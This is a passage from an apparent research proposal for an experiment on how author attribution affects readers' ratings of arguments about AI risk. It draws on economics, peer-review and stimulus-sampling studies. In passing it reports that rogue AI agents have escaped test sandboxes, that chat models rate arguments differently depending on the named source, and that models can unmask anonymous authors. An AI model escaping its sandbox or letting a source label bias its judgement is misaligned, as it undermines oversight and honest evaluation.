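Each name came with a short description, usually a university post and the title of a book. The researchers chose these details to sharpen the contrast within the pair. Participants learned that Wolff had written *Rethinking Marxism*, and that Varoufakis had resigned as finance minister after about six months. Someone who had never heard of either man could still react to those details. The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the name and description, and we can't tell how much of it came from the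 name.

Prestige often changed too. Coase's description mentioned his Nobel Prize, which Milberg had not won. But Paul Krugman, a laureate, was the "less mainstream" alternative to the Harvard economist Dani Rodrik, and agreement did not fall under Krugman's name. Another laureate, Kenneth Arrow, was the less mainstream alternative to John Maynard Keynes on a statement dismissing much of mathematical economics as imprecise. Agreement fell under Arrow's name, but Arrow helped build modern mathematical economics, so participants may just have found it an odd thing for him to say.

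A similar doubt applies to most of the pairs. Javdani and Chang's draft of the paper, *Who Said or What Said?* (2018), described the groups as seeing the actual source, an altered source or no source. They later relabeled the comparison as mainstream against less mainstream. Since the mainstream name was usually the true one, some statements may have sounded more natural under it. Javdani and Chang argue that anyone who noticed a false name would show less bias, which would make their estimates of bias too low. That is plausible for participants who identified the real author, but those who only sensed that the name didn't fit might have rated the statement lower.

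The figure for missing names is harder to interpret. The researchers told this group beforehand that the statements came from scholars in economics, and that they had left out the names so that people would judge only the content. Nobody else received this instruction. It may have made people more critical, which would lower their ratings even if names had no effect. The 0.35 therefore combines the effect of removing names with any effect of telling people why they were missing.

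These participants also saw all 15 statements without names. The researchers later explained that mixing named and unnamed statements might confuse people or draw their attention to the sources. The AI safety design mixes them anyway, so the researcher can compare each reader's ratings of named and unnamed statements, which was impossible for the economists.

All participants read the statements in the same order. This doesn't bias the overall averages, because the names were still assigned at random, but it makes the statements harder to compare with each other. Participants may have been tired or suspicious by the thirteenth statement, so a smaller effect there could come from its position rather than its content. Shuffling the order for each participant would have removed this problem with little extra effort.

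Many economists never took part or did not finish. The participation rate was very roughly 15%, probably an underestimate because the mailing list included people who were not economists. Of the 3,288 who started, 454 left during the background questions and 409 left after they began rating statements. The ethics approval barred the researchers from using incomplete responses. If people who spotted a false name were more likely to quit, the remaining participants would be less observant as a group. Comparing each participant's ratings under the two kinds of name gave almost the same result, 0.23, so differences between the people who stayed do not seem to explain that effect. The researchers could not run this check on the group that was shown no names.

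### Economics students

Javdani and Chang (2025), in *Manufacturing ‘Economics’ Minds*, report the same experiment on 2,735 economics students in 10 countries. They recruited many of the students by asking department chairs to forward an invitation, so nobody knows how many saw it. Agreement fell by 0.16 standard deviations when the source named was less mainstream and by 0.34 when no source was named.

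PhD students reacted most to changes in attribution. A less mainstream name lowered their agreement by 0.23 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for both undergraduates and master's students. Removing the name lowered it by 0.41, compared with 0.28 for undergraduates and 0.27 for master's students. PhD students were also the most likely to say that only substance should count (76.5%, compared with 55.3% of undergraduates).

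Javdani and Chang, who want economics to make more room for other schools of thought, offer two explanations. Years of training may strengthen the bias, or students who think differently may leave before they reach a doctorate. The study cannot separate these explanations because it compared different students at one time rather than following the same people through their degrees.

A simpler possibility is that PhD students know who the authors are. An undergraduate may have no opinion of Milberg, or of Anwar Shaikh, another New School economist on the list. Professional economists reacted to a less mainstream name about as strongly as PhD students did (0.22 and 0.23). If the bias kept growing with time in the field, the professionals should have reacted more strongly, whereas an effect of recognition would level off once people knew the names. The AI experiment has the same problem when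 it compares forum readers with machine learning researchers, because the two groups may recognize different names.

The students' results by politics also complicate the researchers' explanation. Among PhD students, a less mainstream name lowered agreement by 0.19 standard deviations at the far left, 0.25 at the center and 0.62 at the far right. (The 0.25 is from the researchers' table of estimates. The paper's text gives 0.38, as does IZA's *Are economics students more influenced by source authority than argument substance?* (2025), a summary from the institute that published the paper.) Almost all of the increase comes at the far right, whereas among professional economists the biggest step was at the far left. If political distance from the author were the main cause, the two groups' results should be more alike.

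### Two experiments on peer review

Experiments on peer review found larger effects and used some better methods. Huber and colleagues (2022) ran one with an economics paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate, and his former doctoral student Sabiou Inoua. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42, according to *Pandora's Box*, an article that summarizes the experiment. Huber's team invited 3,300 researchers to review the paper, and each invitation named only Smith, only Inoua or neither. When the invitation named Smith, 38.5% accepted, compared with 30.7% when it named neither author and 28.5% when it named Inoua.

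Those percentages measure whether a name persuades people to read something, which the AI experiment does not test. People who agree to review a laureate's paper may also differ from people who agree to review a beginner's, so differences in their verdicts could come from the reviewers. Huber and colleagues dealt with this by taking reviewers who had accepted without seeing a name and randomly giving them one of the three versions. Of these reviewers, 23% recommended rejection under Smith's name, 48% with no name and 65% under Inoua's. The AI experiment should do the same and keep the authors' names out of its invitations, because Yudkowsky's admirers might otherwise be more likely to sign up.

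The team also did this without naming a false author. Smith and Inoua had written the paper together, so each version only left someone out. The method would be hard to copy for AI risk, because it would need a text co-written by a prominent doomer and a prominent skeptic.

The reviewers treated the anonymous paper better than the novice's, but the economists agreed less with unattributed statements than with those under less mainstream names. The most likely reason for the difference is that Javdani and Chang's less mainstream authors were mostly eminent, so even their names added prestige, though the instruction to judge content may have contributed. In either case, leaving out the name doesn't give a neutral baseline for measuring bias, because readers make assumptions about an author they can't identify, and those assumptions depend on what they have been told. For example, "anonymous"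 may suggest a writer with something to hide, while "author's name withheld for this study" does not.

Okike and colleagues (2016) sent reviewers for an orthopedics journal an invented manuscript that contained deliberate errors and was attributed to prestigious authors. Of the reviewers who could see the authors' names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who could not. Yet the two groups found about the same number of errors.

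This is a version of the planted-mistake test. It suggests that the names changed the verdict without making reviewers less able to find mistakes. Reviewers may have trusted famous surgeons on things a manuscript can't show, such as how carefully the surgeons had collected the data, or they may have forgiven mistakes that they would have held against a stranger. But equal counts are informative only if reviewers find a fair number of the mistakes, because a name can hardly affect who catches a mistake that almost everyone misses. The AI experiment would therefore first need a pilot test of its planted mistakes on other readers.

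### How far the results apply to AI safety readers

The peer-review effects are probably a poor guide to how much attribution would sway forum readers. They reflect differences in standing, because the studies compared a laureate with a beginner, or famous surgeons with unnamed authors. The doomer and the skeptic would both be prominent and would differ mainly in which side they take. The effect of 0.22 standard deviations among economists is a better starting point. It would amount to 5.5 points on a 100-point scale if ratings had a standard deviation of 25.

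Even that could be too high. The economists were rating short statements of opinion, most with little supporting argument. The one about women in economics, for instance, has no figures to support its claims that the profession's gender gap is serious and the hurdles are real. The AI passages would give readers more to evaluate, which may weaken the effect of a name. But Huber and colleagues' reviewers had a whole paper in front of them and still reacted strongly to the name. A reviewer is deciding whether to publish, though, which depends on more than whether an argument is sound.

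It is also unclear who would count as mainstream. Nearly all the economists belonged to one profession with one dominant school, so most were likely to lean the same way. A doomer may be an insider on LessWrong but an outsider at a machine learning conference. If the doomer's name raised ratings by 5 points in one group and lowered them by 5 in the other, an average over all 800 participants would show no effect. Effects could also cancel out among the forum readers, some of whom visit mainly to disagree. The researcher would therefore need to break down the results within each group by participants' prior beliefs about AI risk.

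Machine learning researchers may also be influenced by who wrote a paper. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* compares 71 computer science conferences and finds that those where reviewers can see authors' names publish a smaller share of papers by newcomers to the conference. The conferences chose their own review rules, so something else about them could explain the difference.

The largest practical difference may be how well participants know the material. Javdani and Chang could attach false names to fairly obscure statements on a wide range of economic topics, and hardly anyone complained. Forum readers have spent years reading a small group of writers on a single subject, so many would know at once that Yudkowsky had not written a passage arguing that AI is safe, and some could name the real author.

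## Which arguments should be shown, and under whose names?

A researcher has to choose names and passages together, because each passage must be one that readers could believe any of the credited authors wrote.

This rules out the boldest conclusions. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and probably the best-known skeptic, had "zero concerns" about human extinction in October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), so few readers would believe that he had written a passage concluding that AI will probably kill everyone. Readers would be just as unlikely to believe that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had argued the opposite, since *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives his estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe as 99%.

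Passages that argue about a single step are easier to credit to either side, because someone who expects catastrophe can reject a popular argument for it, and a skeptic can admit that one objection fails. For example, Katja Grace, the main author of a well-known list of arguments for AI risk, also wrote *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), which questions whether AI systems would necessarily develop goals opposed to human values. A passage could therefore conclude that greater intelligence would probably give machines power over people, and that this is a reason for concern, without saying how likely a catastrophe is. However, readers may care less about who wrote a modest claim, so the experiment could find smaller effects than it would with a sweeping essay.

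### Where the passages could come from

Grace's *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, published by AI Impacts, is a good place to start. It gives ten arguments, most of them as numbered premises, with objections to each. Six of the topics would supply all 12 passages, with one passage for the argument and one against it on each topic.

| Topic | For high risk | Against high risk |
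|---|---|---|
| Competing goals | People will build very capable systems that pursue goals, and won't manage to make those goals compatible with human welfare | There are many kinds of power, and greater competence may not beat all the others |
| A second species | Humans dominate other animals because of their abilities, so a more able "species" would dominate humans | Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but have not clearly dominated them |
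| Handing over decisions | AI will make better decisions than people, who will let it make most of them and lose control | People already use software that is far better than they are at many tasks, and they haven't lost control |
| Speed | AI could make events move too fast for people to steer them | AI could also speed up the ways in which people take part |
| Black boxes | Developers don't understand how AI systems work inside, so powerful ones could do enormous unintended damage | People have long used biological products without fully understanding them |
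| Large impacts | AI will have very large effects, and large effects tend to bring large risks | Electricity has very large effects, and people don't consider its producers a threat to humanity |

Pairing the passages by topic makes the two sides easier to compare. If all the passages for high risk were about machines with their own goals and all those against it were about economics, researchers might mistake readers' reactions to the subject for reactions to the conclusion.

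The list also includes an argument from expert opinion, which is that typical members of several expert groups put a substantial probability on human extinction or something similar. The experiment should leave it out because it already relies on who holds a view to persuade readers. When AI Impacts posted the list on LessWrong with a poll, one commenter was surprised that this argument ranked as the least compelling. Another replied that it basically becomes a fallacy for anyone who knows the subject. Like most of the economists in Javdani and Chang's survey, these readers reject deference in principle.

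Some popular criticisms of AI risk don't fit either. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct three arguments in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. The "Distraction Argument" concludes that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now. That could be true even if extinction were likely, so a reader could accept the argument without changing their estimate of the risk. The "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument", that people would have many chances to step in before a catastrophe, is about the risk itself and would make a better passage.

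### Making the two sides comparable

On Grace's list, the arguments for high risk are more developed than the objections. The second-species argument, for example, has four steps, while each objection to it takes a sentence or two. One LessWrong commenter called the objections "consistently bad" and thought the people who wrote the list hadn't been talking to good critics. Swoboda and colleagues found a similar imbalance in academic publishing, where hardly anyone had set out the skeptics' case rigorously, although it often appears in interviews and opinion pieces.

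A study that copied the list would compare finished arguments with notes. It would be better to have people who hold each view write its passages and someone from the other side check them for fairness. The skeptical writers could draw on *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, in which a forum reader responds to each item on the list. The commenter who disliked the objections also offered replacements. One was that current AI systems learn from human writing and so already understand human motives quite well, which makes them less likely to misunderstand what people want.

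Length and difficulty are easier to control. *Item-Wise and Distribution-Wise Matching* (2020) describes software that pairs similar items across two sets, such as a male and a female face within a year of each other in age. The same approach would work here. Paired passages could differ by at most 10 words and have the same number of steps and a similar reading level. The passages should also avoid specialist terms, because *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, although highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. If a passage relied on a term like "instrumental convergence" (the idea that almost any goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and stay switched on), it would test the vocabulary of readers new to AI safety rather than their reasoning.

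I would match the passages on clarity and difficulty but let persuasiveness differ, because it is harder to match. Forum readers who already expect catastrophe will tend to find arguments that it is likely more convincing. To get equal ratings from them, a researcher might have to deliberately weaken the passages arguing that the risk is high, and machine learning researchers might then find those passages unconvincing.

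### Weak arguments, and a test without names

The set should include some weak arguments, because names may matter most there. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people in the United States to judge the logic of news comments, some of which contained a fallacy. Each group was told that the comments were written by a human, by an AI, or by one with help from the other, or was told nothing about who wrote them. Sound comments received similar ratings in every group. Flawed comments averaged 3.35 out of 5 when participants were told a human had written them, and 2.40 when the comments had no label. With only sound comments, the study would have found little effect from the labels.

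"Written by a human" is not much like "written by Yann LeCun", so this result doesn't show that famous names would have the same effect. It is still a good reason to include some weaker arguments, but they can't be silly, or nobody will believe that a prominent researcher wrote them. The argument from large impacts might be about right. It's vague, as noted in the list, but intelligent people make it.

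To find out which passages are weak, the researcher should first show them without names to people who won't take part in the main study. If 120 readers from each group rated eight passages each from a pool of 24, every passage would get 40 ratings per group. With a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, each average would be accurate to within about 8 points. That is enough to sort passages into strong, middling and weak, but not to claim that two are equally good. It would also rule out 120 forum readers for the main study, which matters because the community is small.

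The researcher could then draw passages at random from each combination of topic, side and strength. This would make it harder to pick, perhaps unknowingly, the passages that seem most likely to produce a source effect. The procedure would be a version of "Mix-and-Match", a reproducible method for selecting experimental materials that Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis propose in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* (2025).

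Twelve is far fewer than the 100 or more items that researchers may need to detect small effects, according to simulations cited in *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs*. The paper also warns that people get tired if they have to judge too many. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, argues that five to ten can be more than enough if the researcher chooses them to rule out other explanations and reports the result for each one. He reanalyzed a study of when people think it acceptable to reveal someone else's secret misdeed, which used 20 pairs of scenarios and reported that people were more willing to reveal intentional acts. Nearly half the pairs showed no such effect, and the largest effect came from a pair in which a man had cut himself, either on purpose or while chopping vegetables. Simonsohn suspected that participants wanted to get him help, which was not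 what the study was about.

An AI passage could have the same problem. If it mentioned social media companies, for example, LeCun's name might change the ratings because he used to work for Meta. An average over 12 passages would hide this, but a chart showing each passage separately would probably reveal it.

### Claims that have gone out of date

Grace's team last edited the list in August 2024, and some of the claims people made about AI then are no longer usable. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that LeCun argued at an event in Seoul in October 2026 that AI still only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. A passage saying that AI can't do original mathematics would therefore be wrong, and readers would have good reason to doubt that even LeCun had written it.

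Arguments that AI systems always stay where developers put them are also outdated. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports that LeCun blames recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaks in sandboxes, the closed environments where companies test their systems. LeCun doesn't think the incidents show that AI is dangerous, but he doesn't deny that they happened. In 2024, a LessWrong commenter could offer the claim that current AI is "guileless" as a point against the risk. Readers shown that claim today would probably argue about the news.

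An outdated claim could hide a real source effect if nearly everyone rated the passage very low. It wouldn't create a false one, because it would be equally outdated under every name. Passages that depend on how institutions, competition or control work should stay current longer than passages about what the latest system can do.

### What a name tells the reader

A name can affect a reader through the author's fame, expertise, stance on AI risk, group membership, and likeability. LeCun's name combines several of these. Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) introduces him as a Turing Award winner with more than 40 years in the field and reports that he considers fears of extinction "extremely destructive" and wrong. He has also called effective altruism "super toxic", according to Constantin. If EA Forum readers gave a passage a low rating under his name, it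 might be because they disagree with him about AI or because they dislike his insulting effective altruism.

Yudkowsky differs from LeCun in almost all of these respects. He is an insider on LessWrong and lacks formal academic credentials. With one doomer and one skeptic, the experiment would produce a single difference with five possible parts:

doomer's rating − skeptic's rating = fame + expertise + stance + group + likeability

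Each term on the right is the part of the difference that comes from how the two authors compare in that respect. One measurement can't determine five unknowns, so recruiting more readers would make the total more precise without showing how it divides. The result would be a "Yudkowsky against LeCun" effect. Wells and Windschitl warn in *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* that using too few examples of a category limits how far a result generalizes and can leave researchers unsure what they have measured.

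The excludability problem from the debate over party endorsements applies here too, and a single word can cause it. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) point out in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* that people who learn that an imaginary country is a democracy also become more likely to assume it is in Europe. *Do Name-Based Treatments Violate Information Equivalence?* (2021) makes the similar point that names researchers use to signal race or ethnicity can signal other things as well.

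Dafoe and colleagues tested some remedies. Asking people to think about the scenario in the abstract didn't help, and stating more details helped only with those details and others closely connected to them. This suggests that adding "Turing Award winner" would settle what readers think about an author's prizes without affecting whether they like the author. It would also add a difference between the credits, unless both authors had won. I'd give every author the same description, such as "AI researcher" after the name. That would also avoid mistakes about jobs. LeCun, for example, has left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, which he founded, so a description copied from an older article would be wrong.

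### Several names on each side

More names would help if the researcher chose them to differ in useful ways. Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun but is much more worried about AI. Grace's list gives him as a probable supporter of the argument that AI could help people develop catastrophic technologies, based on a 2024 quotation. If machine learning researchers preferred a passage under Bengio's name to the same passage under LeCun's, the prize could hardly be the reason. Bengio isn't a doomer in quite the same sense as Yudkowsky, so comparing their names would also show whether readers respond to an author's general concern about catastrophe or to one particular camp.

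On the other side, the researcher could add Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus dismisses human extinction by 2030 but says that AI already does harm and poses many real risks. Readers would more easily believe that Marcus wrote a passage about the dangers of AI than that LeCun did, but they would learn less from it because Marcus would be conceding less.

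To test whether economists look down on outsiders, Javdani and Chang paired an economist with a prominent scholar from another field in three of their pairs, such as Friedrich Hayek with Sigmund Freud. In the AI experiment, a famous philosopher and a famous engineer on the same side could serve the same purpose.

The researcher should also ask a separate group of readers to rate each name for familiarity, expertise, likeability, membership in the readers' own community and expected view of AI risk. This is better than relying on published lists of who believes what, which may contain errors. Nathan Young, who worked on Grace's list, estimated an 80% chance that a given person endorsed the argument beside their name. Forum readers and machine learning researchers should rate the names separately.

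These ratings would help the researcher find names that are similar in most respects and differ in one. They would not be much more use with a short list, because six names give only six averages. That is far too few to estimate the influence of five qualities, particularly since fame and perceived expertise tend to go together. But if the names of two very different doomers changed readers' ratings of an argument in the same way, their shared view of AI would be a more likely explanation than anything peculiar to either of them.

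### An anonymous author or no author?

Readers can also infer something about the author from the third credit, "Anonymous". On a passage about AI risk, it might suggest an employee of an AI company who is afraid of being fired, which could make a warning more credible. It might equally suggest someone who doesn't want to defend a bad argument in public. Either way, readers would be comparing LeCun with an author they had imagined.

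If the researcher leaves the line blank instead, readers may think the omission is a mistake, try to guess the author, or wonder whether an AI wrote the passage. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, flawed comments with no label scored much closer to those labeled as written by AI, which averaged 2.53, than to those labeled as human. Readers may have been suspicious of unlabeled comments, or the human label may have made them more lenient. AI systems that judge writing also seem to respond to these labels. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that their preferences between texts were balanced when they didn't know the source and shifted when they were told whether it was a human or an AI.

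A better line would be "Written by an AI researcher. Name withheld for this study." Readers would learn that the experimenter removed the name, that the author is human, and that this author has the same profession as the others. They could still guess who it is, which nothing can entirely prevent. I would use this wording for the anonymous credit in the example design. With enough participants, a random half of the unnamed passages could have "Anonymous" instead. That would give about 800 ratings for each wording, enough to find out whether the difference matters much.

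### When the name and the argument disagree

Half the named passages in the example design would have a matched credit, such as LeCun arguing that the risk is low, and half would have a mismatched one. The mismatches are needed to separate the effect of a name from the effect of its fit with the argument. If the doomer's name appeared only on arguments for high risk, readers would learn nothing from it about the author's stance that they couldn't see in the passage.

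When an argument doesn't match the name attached to it, readers may take it as an admission against the author's interest, which should raise the rating. LeCun, for example, would annoy his allies by conceding a point about extinction. But readers may also conclude that someone has made a mistake, which could lower the rating.

It doesn't take much doubt to remove most of the value of an admission. In the earlier example, a reader who started at 20% thought that a skeptic would argue for high risk 8% of the time if the risk were real and 1% of the time if it were not, and so moved to 67%. But that reader trusted the label completely. Say they think one label in twenty is wrong, and that a wrongly labeled passage is worth as much as an anonymous one, which they would expect to see 80% of the time if the risk were real and 40% if it were not. The two likelihoods become

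risk is real: 0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.116

risk is not real: 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0295

and the new probability is

(0.20 × 0.116) / (0.20 × 0.116 + 0.80 × 0.0295) ≈ 50%

The reader should also now think this particular label is about 51% likely to be wrong. A reader can trust 95% of labels in general and still doubt a very surprising one. The passages therefore have to be modest, because readers are more likely to accept a less surprising mismatch.

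A recent experiment on AI systems suggests that a mismatch between an argument and its named source might lower the argument's rating. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) summarizes a preregistered study in which five chat systems and one automated evaluator rated the strength of short policy arguments from 0 to 1. The study attributed each argument to sources that would normally agree with it and to sources that would normally disagree. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol gave a national security argument an average of 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group. For a civil rights argument, the averages were 0.72 and 0.74, respectively. A general dislike of CODEPINK would have lowered the ratings of both arguments when they were attributed to it.

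Because the study had no version without a source, it doesn't quite show that AI systems lower their score for an argument when its named source would be expected to disagree with it. CODEPINK's name might have lowered the score for the national-security argument, or the Republicans' name might have raised it. The effect also varied between systems and was small for GPT-4o. In an earlier, exploratory set of tests that did include unattributed texts, Claude Sonnet 4's scores moved in both directions under unexpected names. It lowered its score for an argument to keep Germany's limit on public debt from 0.65 to 0.60 when the argument was attributed to a center-left politician, because the position seemed inconsistent with her party's. But it raised its score for an argument to relax the limit from 0.65 to 0.75 under the name of Christian Lindner, a politician known for supporting the limit,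 and its stated reason was that his change of mind made the case more credible. The model gave these scores one after another in the same conversations, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

Loi thinks the systems were confusing three questions: whether the reasoning is good, whether the source is credible, and whether the source really said it. Human readers could easily do the same, so a low rating could reflect doubt about the name rather than a low opinion of the argument. After collecting all the ratings, the researcher should therefore ask readers whether any of the names seemed wrong.

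Mismatches between name and argument could also be made believable with a method from Dafoe and colleagues, who suggest describing a scenario in which chance decided the thing the researcher wants to vary. Here, readers could be told that each author had agreed to write the best case for a side chosen by lot. They would then have no reason to take an argument for high risk under LeCun's name as an error or an admission. Any remaining difference between the names would have to come from things like fame, expertise and likeability. If the authors were willing, the story could even be true. However, the result would apply less well to ordinary reading, because people on a forum assume that authors mean what they write. This design would therefore work better as a second experiment than as a replacement for the first.

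### One passage under three credits

A passage based on the second-species argument might read:

> Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but people decide whether chimpanzees keep their forests, because people are much better at planning years ahead, building complicated tools and working together in large numbers. Companies are now trying to build machines that do all three better than people. It isn't clear why this kind of advantage would stop mattering if machines had it over people. The machines wouldn't have to hate people to harm them, just as people who clear forests usually have nothing against chimpanzees and only want the land. This is a reason to think that building such machines would put people's control over their own future at risk.

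The argument includes no probability or date and doesn't depend on what any current system can do. A skeptic could have written it as a fair statement of the other side's best point. Because the argument is famous, some readers will recognize it no matter who is credited.

One third of the readers who get this passage would see "Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI researcher" above it, a matched credit that wouldn't seem odd to readers who know him. Another third would see "Yann LeCun, AI researcher". Some of these readers might be impressed that he would concede so much, and others might think the labels had been mixed up. The rest would see a note that the researcher had withheld the name. Nothing else on the page would change. The credits for Yudkowsky and LeCun would be false, so the researcher would have to tell participants the truth afterwards.

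The table shows invented averages from forum readers for this passage and for its partner, which argues that intelligence doesn't reliably lead to dominance.

| Credit | Passage for high risk | Passage against high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 62 | 49 |
| Name withheld | 55 | 45 |
| LeCun | 51 | 47 |

Yudkowsky's name beats LeCun's by 11 points on the first passage and by 2 on the second, or 6.5 on average. That is the readers' overall preference for his name. The gap is also 9 points larger when he is arguing for his own side:

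(62 − 51) − (49 − 47) = 9

This figure measures how much it matters that the name fits the argument. The study of AI systems used the same comparison. The first passage scored higher than the second however they were credited, but that doesn't affect the result, just as it didn't in the comparison between the two groups of readers.

The middle row shows two differences that the AI study could not show. LeCun's name lowers the high-risk passage's score by 4 points compared with no name, perhaps because readers doubted the label or distrusted him. Yudkowsky's name raises the opposing passage's score by 4, perhaps because readers took it as an honest admission. A single rule about mismatches would not explain both. But each number comes from about 67 forum readers, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance, and the researcher would need to see the same pattern across many passages.

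### The full layout

Each of the six topics has one passage arguing for high risk (H1 to H6) and one arguing against it (L1 to L6). Each reader sees one passage from every topic, so nobody reads both an argument and its reply. Three of a reader's passages argue for high risk and three against, and each credit appears once on each side. Six versions of the survey are enough to put every passage under every credit.

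| Version | Doomer | Skeptic | Name withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H1, L4 | H2, L5 | H3, L6 |
| 2 | H2, L5 | H3, L6 | H1, L4 |
| 3 | H3, L6 | H1, L4 | H2, L5 |
| 4 | H4, L1 | H5, L2 | H6, L3 |
| 5 | H5, L2 | H6, L3 | H4, L1 |
| 6 | H6, L3 | H4, L1 | H5, L2 |

The researcher would assign the versions at random within each group, giving each version to 66 or 67 of the 400 forum readers and the same number of machine learning researchers. The survey software would shuffle the passages for each reader.

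In this layout, every reader sees the doomer argue once for high risk and once against it, and likewise for the skeptic. If both of the doomer's passages had Yudkowsky's name on them, many forum readers would realize that something was wrong. Using two names on each side would solve this. A reader might see Yudkowsky arguing for high risk and Bengio arguing against it, or the other way round, and LeCun and Marcus would split the skeptic's passages in the same way. Each reader would see each name only once, and the passages under each name would receive 800 ratings in total, half of them on passages that fit that person's views.

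Readers would still see two mismatches among their six passages, and the first might make them suspicious of everything after it. As a check, the researcher could repeat the analysis using only the first passage each person read. That would leave 800 ratings, about 267 under each credit, from people who could not yet have noticed a pattern. The estimates would be much less precise, but if the names had a clearly larger effect on those first ratings than on later ones, suspicion would be a likely reason.

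## What if readers recognize the argument?

Some readers will have seen a passage before and know who wrote it, so they will know that any other attribution is false. A researcher can prevent this by using unpublished passages.

Writing style is harder to hide. Readers' sense of style can mislead them, as when the programmer who wrote the anti-kibitzer script mistook other people's comments for Yudkowsky's. But readers can detect a false attribution without identifying the real author if they notice that a passage doesn't sound like the person named.

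Readers can also recognize an argument, no matter who wrote the passage. The paperclip maximizer is an imaginary AI that pursues its one goal, making paperclips, until nothing is left for people. Many readers connect it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made it famous. Recognizing it doesn't prove that the credit is false, because LeCun could repeat Bostrom's example to discuss it. But a reader who thinks of Bostrom whichever name is credited may pay little attention to that name. A reader who made up their mind about the argument years ago may judge it the same way under any name.

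### Scott Alexander's experiment

In 2016 the psychiatrist Scott Alexander used his blog Slate Star Codex, which was popular with forum readers, to test whether essays could persuade people to worry about AI (*AI Persuasion Experiment Results*). He asked about 3,000 readers to each read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date. Four were about AI risk: a post from the popular blog Wait But Why, a draft by Alexander, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, a control, was by the physicist Sean Carroll and discussed whether we live in a computer simulation. Alexander put all five on his site and removed anything that identified their authors.

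Readers then rated their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. About half had also rated it before reading, and average concern rose by 0.5 points. The four AI essays raised concern significantly more than the control did, but the differences among them were not significant. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later, although only 2,347 of the original 3,627 participants took the second survey.

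About 67% of readers had no idea who had written their essay, 23% had a vague guess, and 10% were fairly sure. That is less recognition than one might expect, since the participants were Alexander's own readers, one of the essays was his, and 60% said they knew the AI risk debate at least fairly well. The percentages measure readers' confidence, not their accuracy. They are also averages over all the essays, so with five groups of equal size, 10% could mean that half the readers of one essay were fairly sure of its author and no other readers were.

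Alexander didn't vary the authors' names, so his experiment didn't measure a source effect, but every participant knew he was running it. One commenter suspected that some had raised their answers out of politeness, and wondered whether the study would replicate under "someone less beloved". In an attribution experiment, a popular host wouldn't create a false source effect, because readers would have the same host whichever author was credited. They might still answer differently for a host they like, so it would be safer for someone who isn't well known on the forums to run the study.

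The comments also show how familiarity can affect a rating. One reader gave up on Cantor's essay at the paperclip maximizer because it assumed that readers would expect a clever machine to see that paperclips are pointless. The reader had never expected that and felt patronized. Another complained that they already knew most of the arguments. But overall, people who knew only a little about AI risk became 0.8 points more concerned, which Alexander thought was not much different from the average of 0.5.

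### How often people guess correctly

*Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) covers three computing conferences that hid authors' names from reviewers and asked them to guess who wrote the papers. At the three conferences, 10%, 19% and 26% of reviews included a correct guess. When reviewers guessed, they named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time. Reviewers who considered themselves experts guessed more often, but were no more likely to be right. At the conference that asked what the guesses were based on, the most common answer was the paper's topic.

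People do much worse with less text. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, showed 20 graduate researchers the titles and abstracts of five papers each, and listed five possible authors from the same field for each paper. The researchers ranked the true author first 11% of the time, and a language model did so 42% of the time. Random guessing would have given 20%. The topics may have misled the researchers, or the scoring may have counted ties as misses.

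Hiding names can still make a difference when some readers could find out who the authors are. Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021), in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?*, studied a machine learning conference that stopped showing reviewers the authors' names in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious third of authors fell, even though nearly half of that year's papers were online before the conference made its decisions. The study compares different years, so something else could have contributed to the drop.

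Based on these figures, perhaps 10% to 25% of readers would identify the author of a passage from a real essay. The share could be higher among forum readers, because they follow a small group of writers. It should be much lower for unpublished passages.

### Asking an AI who wrote it

Readers can now also ask an AI who wrote a text. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could identify an author from a single text, without web access or a list of candidates. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 confidential reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. It also identified the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments, and 69% when the user had posted more than 500 times in that part of the site over the past year.

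The models did best with authors whose writing they had probably seen often in training. Fable 5.2 named the author of all 15 stories by writers with more than a million ratings on the book site Goodreads, but only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there. It also did better on longer stories, naming the author of 14% of those under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. In *AuthBench* (2026), a test of systems that match texts by the same author, the best system's success rate similarly rose from 19% on short documents to 54% on the longest.

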